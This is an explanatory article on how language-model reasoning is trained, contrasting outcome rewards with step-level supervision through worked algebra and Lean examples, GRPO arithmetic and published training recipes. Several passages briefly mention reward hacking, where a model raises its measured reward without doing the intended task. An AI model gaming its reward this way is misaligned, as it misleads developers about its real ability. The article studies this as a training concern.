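# Supervising the Intermediate States of Language Model Reasoning

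## What is an intermediate semantic state?

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Given a math or programming problem, a current model usually writes a chain of thought before its final answer. This can run to many pages and include equations, remarks and changes of plan. A step is a unit of this work that advances the solution, and a trajectory is a complete attempt, from the problem to the final answer. The intermediate semantic state is the content of the partial solution at a given point on a trajectory, regardless of how it is worded. It includes the claims in place, the current values of variables and what remains to be shown.

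Models learn in two broad ways, by imitation and by reward. Training by imitation adjusts the model's parameters to make existing text, or an expert's worked solution, more probable. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the model produces its own trajectories, something scores them, and the parameters shift to make the high-scoring ones more probable. The score often comes from a verifier, a program that checks an answer, a step or a proof by fixed rules. It may compare a number with an answer key or run a program against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the verifier usually checks only the end of the trajectory. Supervising the intermediate states would mean judging the work that leads up to it.

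### From text to meaning

Suppose a model is asked to find x, where x and y are real numbers satisfying x − y = 2 and 3x + y = 18. The answer is 5, with y = 3, but suppose the model produces these five steps.

| Step | Text of the attempt | Added to the state | A correct step would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Since x − y = 2, we have x = y + 2. | x = y + 2 | x = y + 2 |
| 2 | Substituting in the second equation, 3(y + 2) + y = 18. | 3(y + 2) + y = 18 | 3(y + 2) + y = 18 |
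| 3 | Expanding, 4y + 2 = 18. | 4y + 2 = 18 | 4y + 6 = 18 |
| 4 | So y = 4. | y = 4 | y = 3 |
| 5 | Therefore x = 6. | x = 6 | x = 5 |

The state after any step consists of the two given equations, everything in the third column up to and including that row, and, until the last row, the open task of finding x. The error is in step 3, where 3(y + 2) should expand to 3y + 6 but only the y was multiplied by 3. Steps 4 and 5 follow validly from the resulting false equation. The final result satisfies one of the given equations, since 6 − 4 = 2, but not the other, since 3 · 6 + 4 = 22.

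*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a study of how to trace a bad outcome back to the stage that caused it, describes the relation between text and state with a map φ. If S_t is the text after t steps, then Z_t = φ(S_t) is its meaning: the claims established, the values derived, and the strategy in use. The map is many-to-one. For example, φ sends "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus x equals 5" to the same state, although their tokens differ. "Established" has to mean "put forward as settled" here, because the state after step 3 contains a false equation.

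How much φ should ignore is a matter of choice. Suppose it kept only what follows logically from the text. The two given equations already imply that y = 3 and x = 5, so every prefix of a correct solution would land in one and the same state, and the solver would never appear to make progress. A useful φ therefore records what the solver has actually derived. Emadi adds a formal condition called lumpability. Whenever φ(s) = φ(s′),

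P(Z_{t+1} = z | S_t = s) = P(Z_{t+1} = z | S_t = s′) for every state z.

This condition means that where the solution goes next depends on what the text so far means, not on how it is phrased. Emadi points out that one can always meet the condition by splitting states more finely, but this creates more states. At the extreme, every text is its own state, and φ no longer abstracts from anything.

A related idea gives a practical test of whether a model tracks states at all. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In these domains, two sequences that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states must differ in some continuation, though perhaps only a long one. The researchers trained models on turn-by-turn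 directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models contained physically impossible streets, and route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Their more extreme toy example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows. A player who knows nothing about the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A plausible next step is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right state.

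### Where the state is held

*Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning by language models, defines the state of a computation as all the information that characterises it at a given instant. It distinguishes three places where the state can be held. The first is the model's hidden activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each token. The second is an external tool, such as a Python interpreter or the proof assistant Lean, which is software that checks every inference of a formal proof. The third is the text itself, where a chain of thought simulates a state by describing it.

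*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model generating text to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person may read the board and add one word. Similarly, only the tokens carry over from one cycle of generation to the next. Software does cache activations to save time, but the cache holds only what the model would otherwise recompute from the tokens.

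The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that intermediate values in a chain of thought are not indexed, typed or managed. In the example, "y = 4" is just a string of characters, so if a later line corrected it to 3, nothing would force x to change.

The text may also mean something different to the model than it does to a reader. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a process that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from earlier ones. A variant could add ten to each number when writing it and subtract ten when reading it. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well. So the state a reader extracts with φ may differ from the state the model's next step depends on. The example shows that this is possible, but not how much the two states differ in ordinary chains of thought.

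In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) studied the activations of LLaMA 3.1 8B on 1,319 school arithmetic problems. The model solved 84.6% of the problems with a written chain and 8.7% when told to answer directly. They then copied the activations of a single token from the written chain into the direct-answer run and let the model continue. At least one of these copies led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems. The six exceptions were among the problems the model had also failed with the written chain.

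That headline figure overstates how reliably transplants work, because each problem allowed one try for every token at about half of the network's layers, and one success was enough. Single transplants worked between 18% and 33% of the time, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the activations behind successful transplants with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. Most of the effect still depends on what the activations contain, and it shows that a model can hold a correct partial solution even when its written chain goes wrong.

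Asperti and colleagues call this internal state soft and probabilistic, in contrast to the discrete state of a proof assistant. On narrow tasks, it can be more definite. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps, and found that the models consistently learned one of two interpretable procedures. Those models were trained for exactly that task, and open-ended mathematics offers no such targeted training.

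### State in code, prose and formal proof

In programming, the state is the contents of memory and the point that execution has reached. An interpreter maintains this state whether or not the model does, and tracing software can log it. The code-reasoning benchmark *CoRE* (2026) uses logs of every variable's value as the ground truth for questions about intermediate states. Steps 3 to 5 of the example, written in Python, might be `y = (18 - 2) / 4` and then `x = y + 2`. The interpreter would compute 4.0 and 6.0 without raising an error, and its record of the state would be exact even though the reasoning is wrong. The mistake would show up only if someone added a test, such as whether `3 * x + y` equals 18.

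Prose mathematics has no such record. According to Asperti and colleagues, the state is implicit in the narrative and nothing external enforces it. A writer may skip a step with "clearly", and the rest of the argument often remains readable despite a local error. The reader has to reconstruct what has been shown and what is left to prove.

A formal proof has a formally defined state. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a proof state is an ordered sequence of goals, each with its own local assumptions. A tactic is a command that changes this state. It either fails or succeeds and leaves a list of further goals, which may be empty. The five-step attempt is written below in Lean, in the style of *Proofs with structure*, a chapter of an online Lean textbook.

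```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h1 : x - y = 2) (h2 : 3 * x + y = 18) : x = 6 := by
  have s1 : x = y + 2 := by linarith only [h1]
  have s2 : 3 * (y + 2) + y = 18 := by linarith only [h2, s1]
  have s3 : 4 * y + 2 = 18 := by linarith only [s2]
  have s4 : y = 4 := by linarith only [s3]
  linarith only [s1, s4]
```

The first line states the problem, with the attempt's own answer as the claim to prove. Each `have` introduces an intermediate fact under a name, and `linarith` tries to derive it from the facts in square brackets. The documentation of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, describes `linarith` as a decision procedure for linear equations and inequalities over domains like the real numbers, so its verdict on every line here is exact. After step 2, Lean displays this state:

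```
x y : ℝ
h1 : x - y = 2
h2 : 3 * x + y = 18
s1 : x = y + 2
s2 : 3 * (y + 2) + y = 18
⊢ x = 6
```

The last line is the goal. At step 3 the tactic fails with the message that `linarith` "failed to find a contradiction" (the tactic assumes the opposite of a claim and looks for a conflict). Steps 4 and 5 would both pass if `s3` were available, because each follows from the facts it cites. The word `only` limits `linarith` to those facts. Without it, `linarith` would use every hypothesis in view, and since `h1`, `h2` and `s3` contradict one another, it could prove any linear claim, including y = 100.

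Changing `s3` to `4 * y + 6 = 18`, `s4` to `y = 3` and the goal to `x = 5` repairs the proof. Step 3 then adds the correct equation to the display, step 4 adds `y = 3`, and Lean shows "No goals" after step 5.

The `have` lines make this script easy to read because they state the new facts, but many tactics don't show their results in the script. In another exercise from *Proofs with structure*, the goal is to show that x ≠ 1 given 3x = 2, and the command `apply ne_of_lt` changes the goal to x < 1. A textbook author would write "it suffices to prove that x < 1". The Lean script names only the lemma, so readers have to look at the displayed state to see the new goal.

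### Feedback on outcomes and on steps

Outcome supervision bases feedback only on the final result of a trajectory, while process supervision gives feedback on individual steps or intermediate states. Emadi describes the difference in terms of the data the learner receives. Under outcome supervision, the data are pairs (τ, R), where τ is the whole trajectory and R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Process supervision adds a validity label r for each of the H steps, giving (τ, r_0, …, r_{H−1}, R). The learner has the full text in both cases, but outcome supervision doesn't label which parts of it were sound. Inferring this from R alone is the credit assignment problem.

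In the example, R = 0. The step labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 if they mark whether each step follows from the text before it, and 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 if they mark whether the resulting state is still correct. The second reading suits the method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a kind of process reward model (PRM), which is a learned model that scores the steps of a partial solution. In this method, a step can break a valid state or repair a broken one. Step 3 breaks the state, and a sixth line that read "wait, 3 times 2 is 6" and reworked the values would repair it.

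Feedback is sparse if it comes once per trajectory and dense if it comes at many points within it. Outcome supervision is therefore sparse, while process supervision can range from a label on every step to a check on every tenth. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) contrasts the usual binary reward with a "dense" one based on the edit distance between the finished output and a target sequence. That reward gives partial credit but doesn't score any intermediate point separately. Similarly, giving the answer 6 partial credit for being close to 5 would provide no separate feedback on step 3.

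### The diagnosis in *Thinking Machines*

Asperti and colleagues use the notion of state to explain why language models have found formal proof harder than either code or informal mathematics. They do not blame the architecture, which in their view could represent and update structured information. Their explanation has three parts:

- Training seldom puts any constraint on the semantic states between the problem and the answer.
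- The feedback that models get from proof assistants is mostly sparse and binary, a bare pass or fail.
- Many interfaces give models only limited or brittle access to the proof state as it changes.

Code escapes the difficulty because the interpreter keeps the state, and prose escapes it because small inconsistencies do little harm.

If this diagnosis is right, denser and more informative feedback on states should yield better reasoners. The diagnosis is an interpretation based on comparing published systems, including Minerva, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimina-Prover, and no experiment in the review isolates one cause from the others. Scarce data is an obvious alternative explanation, since the review reports that formal proof corpora are several orders of magnitude smaller than the supply of code. The review asserts, without measuring it, that the gap would persist even with more proofs to learn from.

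The claim about sparse feedback also needs a qualification, because at least some of the sparseness comes from how training uses the proof assistant. According to the review, the software returns a new list of goals after each successful tactic, and the validity of a single tactic is one possible reward signal. In the five-step attempt, an answer key shows only that 6 is wrong, whereas Lean reports an error at step 3.

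## What do current training stages supervise, and why not the steps?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text. They then use imitation of worked solutions, training on preferences between whole answers, and RLVR, in an order that varies between developers. Each stage has a loss, a number that training reduces by using its gradient to adjust the model's parameters. None of these losses contains a term for whether a step is valid, although training does cover every step of a solution in one sense, because every token the model learns to write contributes to the gradient.

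### Predicting and imitating text

For a text of T tokens, the pretraining loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_{t=1}^{T} log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and x_t for the token at position t. Behind each probability is a score for the token, and the derivative of one term of the loss with respect to these scores is P_θ(v) − 1 for the token v that comes next in the text, and P_θ(v) for every other token v. A training step therefore pushes up the score of the token in the text and pushes down the rest, by amounts that depend only on the model's current probabilities. Truth does not enter the formula.

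If the faulty line "Expanding, 4y + 2 = 18" from the earlier example appears in the training text, the loss trains the model to write "2" after "4y +", although 6 would be correct. The model can still learn the rule because correct expansions presumably outnumber wrong ones in any large collection of text, not because the loss favors correct steps.

Some developers use another model's predictions as the training target. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a Meta model for consumer hardware that learned from a larger model, Muse Spark. For the first 95% of pretraining, the loss measured only how far the smaller model's probabilities were from the teacher's, based on the teacher's 256 highest scores at each position. This target contains more information than a single token because it includes plausible alternatives, but the loss still doesn't check whether any claim in the text is true.

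Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. *TRACE* (2026), a project on agents that investigate causes, fine-tuned a model on 1,200 filtered teacher trajectories and applied the loss only to the model's own turns. Prompts and tool outputs stayed in the context but were excluded from the loss. In principle, developers could exclude a bad line in the same way, but they would first need a way to locate it.

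Filters usually work on whole trajectories. For Muse Glimmer, Meta kept teacher trajectories whose reward exceeded a threshold, then removed the rewards and the graders' output from the text. A filter that checks the final answer would reject the five-step attempt from the earlier example, which ends in x = 6. It would accept this variant:

> Expanding, 4y + 2 = 18. So 4y = 12 and y = 3. Therefore x = 5.

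The variant contains the same false equation and a second error that cancels it. Fine-tuning on this variant makes both wrong lines more probable, along with the right answer.

### Comparing whole answers

Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgment about which is better. A reward model learns to assign each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), usually by minimising

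−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends on one score per answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, shows how little of this feedback concerns the reasoning. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear average difference. During reinforcement learning, the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, because the developers wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. A separate safety model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, but it was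 trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", so it didn't assess whether the reasoning was valid.

### One number for every token

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on training models after pretraining, gives the general form of the update that follows an attempt:

Δθ ∝ Ψ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the model continues the text s_t with the token a_t. The gradient points in the direction that makes this token more likely. The size of Ψ_t sets how far to move, and a negative Ψ_t reverses the direction. The reinforcement learning literature calls s_t a state, but s_t is the text so far, not the semantic state.

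The simplest choice for Ψ_t is the final reward r, here 1 or 0. Using r alone makes the updates noisy, so developers subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the average reward on that question. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible continuations sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and the term containing b averages to 0. The difference r − b is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the attempt did than expected.

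An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which estimates the future reward at every token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, does without this network. It samples a group of G attempts at the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation, which puts questions with different spreads of reward on a common scale:

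A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

The probability of a whole attempt is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Multiplying that sum by A_i gives every token of attempt i the same weight. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from Z.ai, writes the advantage as Â_{i,t}, where t indexes the token, but t does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so the value is the same for every token in an attempt. The full GRPO objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither addition depends on whether a step is valid.

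Suppose a model makes four attempts at the earlier example, x − y = 2 and 3x + y = 18, and only one succeeds.

| Attempt | Course of the solution | Answer | r | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substitutes x = y + 2, then expands 3(y + 2) as 3y + 2 | 6 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Substitutes x = y + 2 and makes no error | 5 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 3 | Matches attempt 2 up to y = 3, then computes x as y − 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
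| 4 | Adds the equations, but gets 4x = 16 instead of 4x = 20 | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 1/4. The squared deviations are 9/16 for the correct attempt and 1/16 for each of the others, so their average is 3/16 and the standard deviation is √3/4, or about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58.

Attempt 3 is correct until its last line, but its derivation of y = 3 gets the same negative weight as the slip in that line. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises outcome rewards for giving no credit to the correct steps of a partly successful solution. Comparing attempts within the group partly corrects this. If attempts 2 and 3 share their wording up to y = 3, the weights on that stretch add up to 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15, and only the slip ends up with a negative total. But long chains of thought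 rarely share more than their opening words, and after that any correction depends on how the model generalises from one wording to another.

Tokens with equal weights can still affect the update by different amounts. A token that the model already gave a probability near 1 has a gradient near 0, so the update mostly changes predictions at points where the model could easily have written something else. These may or may not be the points that decided the solution.

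When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the differences from the mean are zero and the group provides no training signal. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that generates simulated office tasks, drops such groups from training. A group of four failed attempts would therefore give the model nothing to learn from, even if one attempt was correct up to its last line. Z.ai instead looks for problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models can solve.

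Finer rewards help with this, but they don't locate errors. *BIRD-RL* (2026) trains models on database tasks, and its reward is the fraction of tests that the finished query passes. The paper says it does this because the quality of reasoning is hard to verify directly. A query that passes seven of ten tests gets a reward of 0.7, and GRPO turns this into one advantage for the entire output.

PPO's value function could in principle distinguish good parts of an attempt from bad ones, since its estimate should fall after a damaging step. But it learns from the training rewards. If those come only at the end, it predicts whether the attempt will succeed without checking whether any step is correct.

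### DeepSeek's case against step rewards

DeepSeek's strongest argument for outcome rewards was their success in training R1-Zero, a precursor of R1. The company skipped imitation and applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model. The reward gave equal weight to two parts, one for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. For each question the model made 16 attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. If only one of the 16 succeeded, its advantage was √15 ≈ 3.87, and GRPO applied that number to every token in the attempt. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

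DeepSeek also tried a PRM, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists it among the unsuccessful attempts. The developers had these objections:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means that the model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the pipeline.

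DeepSeek found the process reward model (PRM) useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but its benefits were too limited to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. DeepSeek also tried tree search, which needed a model to estimate the value of partial answers, but could not get that model to improve steadily.

DeepSeek's discussion is more an experience report than a controlled test. It gives no scores for the PRM runs, and DeepSeek warns that its failures do not show that the approach cannot produce good reasoners. The discussion does not justify the word "inevitably", and experiments are needed to determine whether step rewards can remain reliable under heavy optimisation.

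The objections also apply more to learned reward models than to supervising steps. On reasoning tasks, DeepSeek rejected all neural reward models, including those that score only outcomes, because they were prone to reward hacking. A proof assistant avoids most of the objections. Its tactics already divide a proof into steps, and it can check them without human labels or a learned scorer that a model could fool. So the case against PRMs for general reasoning doesn't apply to domains with exact checks.

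DeepSeek also wanted the model to be free to explore, and hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might keep it from discovering better ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report published in *Nature*, that the key is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. R1-Zero's success supports the claim that these ingredients suffice for large gains, but it doesn't show that the same computing power would have achieved less with good step feedback.

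The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds stability as a reason to use outcome rewards. It reports that step rewards help inconsistently, with weaker results in creative writing than in coding, and that many learned scorers rate some intermediate steps too highly. Developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning have another reason not to reward it.

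Even DeepSeek supervised the chain of thought to some extent. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek was thus willing to reward properties of the intermediate text that a simple rule could measure, which did not include validity.

### The recipes of 2026

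DeepSeek's next major recipe, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keeps GRPO but changes much of the rest. The table compares the feedback in four published recipes.

| Report | Rewards on tasks with checkable answers | Rewards on other tasks | Feedback on each token after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Fixed rules for answers, tests and format | Learned models of helpfulness and safety | None |
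| *GLM-5* | Correct or incorrect, from judge models or evaluation systems | Rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models | Teacher probabilities, in the final stage |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rule-based verifiers and test cases | A generative reward model, guided by rubrics | Teacher probabilities, in the final stage |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | Verifiers and task success | Reward models | Teacher probabilities, before reinforcement learning |

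None of these accounts of reinforcement learning includes a PRM, and the 2026 recipes still reward results on reasoning tasks. They are less strict than R1 about how answers are checked, since Z.ai uses models to judge whether some are correct. Like DeepSeek, Z.ai worries about gaming, at least with reward models that output only a score. It considers generative reward models, which write out an evaluation, harder to exploit but noisier, and it combines both kinds with fixed rules.

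A rubric is a list of criteria for a judge to apply. DeepSeek uses rubric rewards for tasks that are hard to verify, and the model under training also serves as the judge. A rubric could include whether each step follows from the last, but DeepSeek's description of the pipeline doesn't list the criteria, so it's unclear whether any of these rewards apply to individual steps.

The larger change is on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own attempt, and a teacher model computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been under its own predictions. In GLM-5's final stage, the following term replaces the GRPO advantage:

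Â_{i,t} = log [π_teacher(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t}) / π_θ(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})].

Now the right-hand side depends on t. Suppose the student reaches "4y +" in the example and writes "2", a token to which it gives a probability of 0.4 and the teacher 0.02. The advantage at this token, where the error occurs, is log(0.02/0.4) ≈ −3.0. The tokens before it, where the two models agree, get values near zero. The method needs no step labels and no definition of a step, so it avoids two of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs. It also doesn't need a group of attempts, and Z.ai uses one attempt per prompt.

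The teacher's signal is still a judgment about text. Suppose the student opens a line with "Thus" at a probability of 0.5, while the teacher favors "So" and gives "Thus" only 0.05. The advantage is log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3, which penalizes a harmless difference in wording almost as much as the false equation. If the teacher is prone to the same algebra mistake and gives "2" a probability of 0.6, the advantage is positive and training makes the mistake more likely.

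DeepSeek has gone furthest with this method. It trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distills more than ten of them into one student. This entirely replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. DeepSeek compares the student's and specialist's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, because the estimate from a single sampled token is noisy. Meta uses distillation earlier, between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that it consistently improved the results of reinforcement learning.

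An older comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* suggests why a strong teacher is attractive. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 mathematics examination. A model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's solutions scored 72.6%. The gap can't be attributed to denser feedback alone, because the imitating model also learned from the solutions of a much larger and more capable model.

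These recipes come mostly from developers who release their models' weights. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes both R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as trained with sparse feedback on the entire response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally not published comparable detail about their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies reward steps. Even Meta's list of reward models, verifiers and task-success signals is too general to show whether Muse Glimmer was rewarded for individual steps.

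The teacher in distillation must also have learned somewhere which steps are good. DeepSeek's specialists learned this through fine-tuning and GRPO, and Z.ai's teachers are earlier checkpoints of GLM-5, taken from its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stages. On checkable problems, the token-level feedback in these pipelines therefore comes largely from imitated text and grades on final answers.

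## What does a verdict on the final answer leave out?

Grading only the final answer has two problems. The grade contains very little information, however long the attempt was, and it can be a poor measure of the steps, because invalid reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. Sampling more attempts adds information, but it doesn't help if the grades reward bad steps.

### The information in one verdict

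Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p. A pass/fail verdict on one attempt then provides, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This quantity is the entropy of the verdict, and it measures how uncertain the result was beforehand. It peaks at 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to 0.08 bits at 1%, where a failure surprises nobody. The length of the attempt does not appear in the formula, so at the same success rate a verdict on 50,000 tokens of reasoning contains no more information than a verdict on 50.

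*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this to derive a limit on learning. The update after an attempt τ is a direction, ∇ log π_θ(τ), multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the attempt, which the model wrote itself, so all the update's information about the reward comes from the advantage. An advantage with B possible values carries at most log₂ B bits, or one bit if it only distinguishes pass from fail.

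By this count, a training run with about 10,000 math problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. The same count gives 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Thinking Machines tested whether a model needs only a few trainable parameters to absorb so little information. It used LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. In reinforcement learning, the smallest add-on for Llama 3.1 8B, with 3 million parameters, performed as well as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, small add-ons fell behind once they ran out of capacity. Thinking Machines cautions that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. An algorithm that also learned to predict how its environment responds could learn more from each attempt.

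The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. For most of pretraining, the model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits. Reinforcement learning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token on chains of more than 10,000 tokens, and less than 0.000001 on agent tasks that run to a million tokens.

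Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. Many of the bits in pretraining are also of little use, such as those that record the exact wording of a message board comment. Ord suspects that the shortage of information affects breadth more than depth, so that reinforcement learning produces large gains on the tasks developers choose but few unplanned abilities elsewhere.

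The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, adds that the success rate matters as well as the length. Patel's graph compares H(p), the average information in a right-or-wrong verdict, with −log₂ p, the information a model gains from seeing a correct answer to which it gave probability p. On this graph, the verdict overtakes the correct answer when p exceeds one half, but only because the graph compares an average over both verdicts with the surprise at one particular answer. Anyone who knows the correct answer can work out the verdict on a guess, so the verdict can never contain more information than the answer. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the correct one provides 1.49 bits on average, while a verdict on a sampled guess provides 0.91. This correction doesn't affect Patel's main point that a model that almost always fails learns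 almost nothing from being told it failed.

### Groups without a gradient

GRPO doesn't even use all of this information, because the reward provides no gradient when every attempt in a group fails. If 16 attempts each succeed independently with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. The table extends a calculation in *I-SDPO* (2026), which covers the success rates from 10% to 30%.

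| Success rate per attempt | Information per verdict | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 18.5% |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 2.8% |
| 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.33% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.002% |

The average success rate over a dataset can hide how many groups are empty. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 60% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Its average is about 30%, and at that rate the table shows almost no empty groups. But 98% of the groups on the hard half contain no success, so about 49% of all groups are empty.

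Groups with mixed results also differ in how much they contribute. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the update for a group of G attempts with k successes:

σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here s̄₊ is the average gradient of the successful attempts' log-probabilities, and s̄₋ is the same average for the failed attempts. The difference between them sets the direction of the update, and σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, sets its strength. With 16 attempts, σ is 0 if none succeeds, 0.24 if one does, and 0.5 if eight do.

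Many groups in training provide no gradient because every attempt in the group receives the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a run on MATH competition problems, with groups of eight, 58.8% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The paper treats the rise as a sign that models don't outgrow the problem, but these groups include ones where every attempt succeeded, which become more common as a model improves.

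*VeriGate* (2026) treats groups in which every attempt succeeds as mostly harmless and attributes the trouble to hard problems, many of which still earned no reward after a full pass through the training data. On these problems, the update comes only from the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which may even cause the model to unlearn. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of another training run.

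*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. A weak model would fail more often in training and score lower on tests, so the correlation doesn't establish how much the missing gradients reduce performance.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems on which no attempt succeeds a "dead zone". Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems, even with 16 tries at each. The paper's method starts attempts partway through a reference solution, and further along for harder problems, so that some attempts succeed. This requires a worked solution.

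*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a model that could run code but failed all eight attempts at one problem. Four attempts used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter, and a fifth reached the token limit after one failed call. The other three ran the interpreter until they reached the limit of eight turns, then settled on an algorithm that tracked the wrong state. The five that ran out of tokens needed to start computing sooner, while the other three needed a different algorithm. Because all eight failed, GRPO gave each an advantage of zero and discarded this difference.

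*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) blames scoring the outcome with a single number, not reinforcement learning itself, because many environments with verifiers also return detailed text.

### What a signal on every token adds

Imitation avoids the problem of empty groups because it doesn't depend on the model succeeding first. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic tasks about diagnosing failed AI training runs. In a pilot, fine-tuning on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised a model's score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785. Fifteen steps of GRPO from the same starting point raised it to 0.314, even though the verifier awarded partial credit.

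Fifteen steps is a short run. In the main experiment, Sagtani and Garg ran GRPO for 60 steps to measure what it adds to fine-tuning. It added 0.22 points on familiar tasks, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample, so GRPO probably had few differences to learn from.

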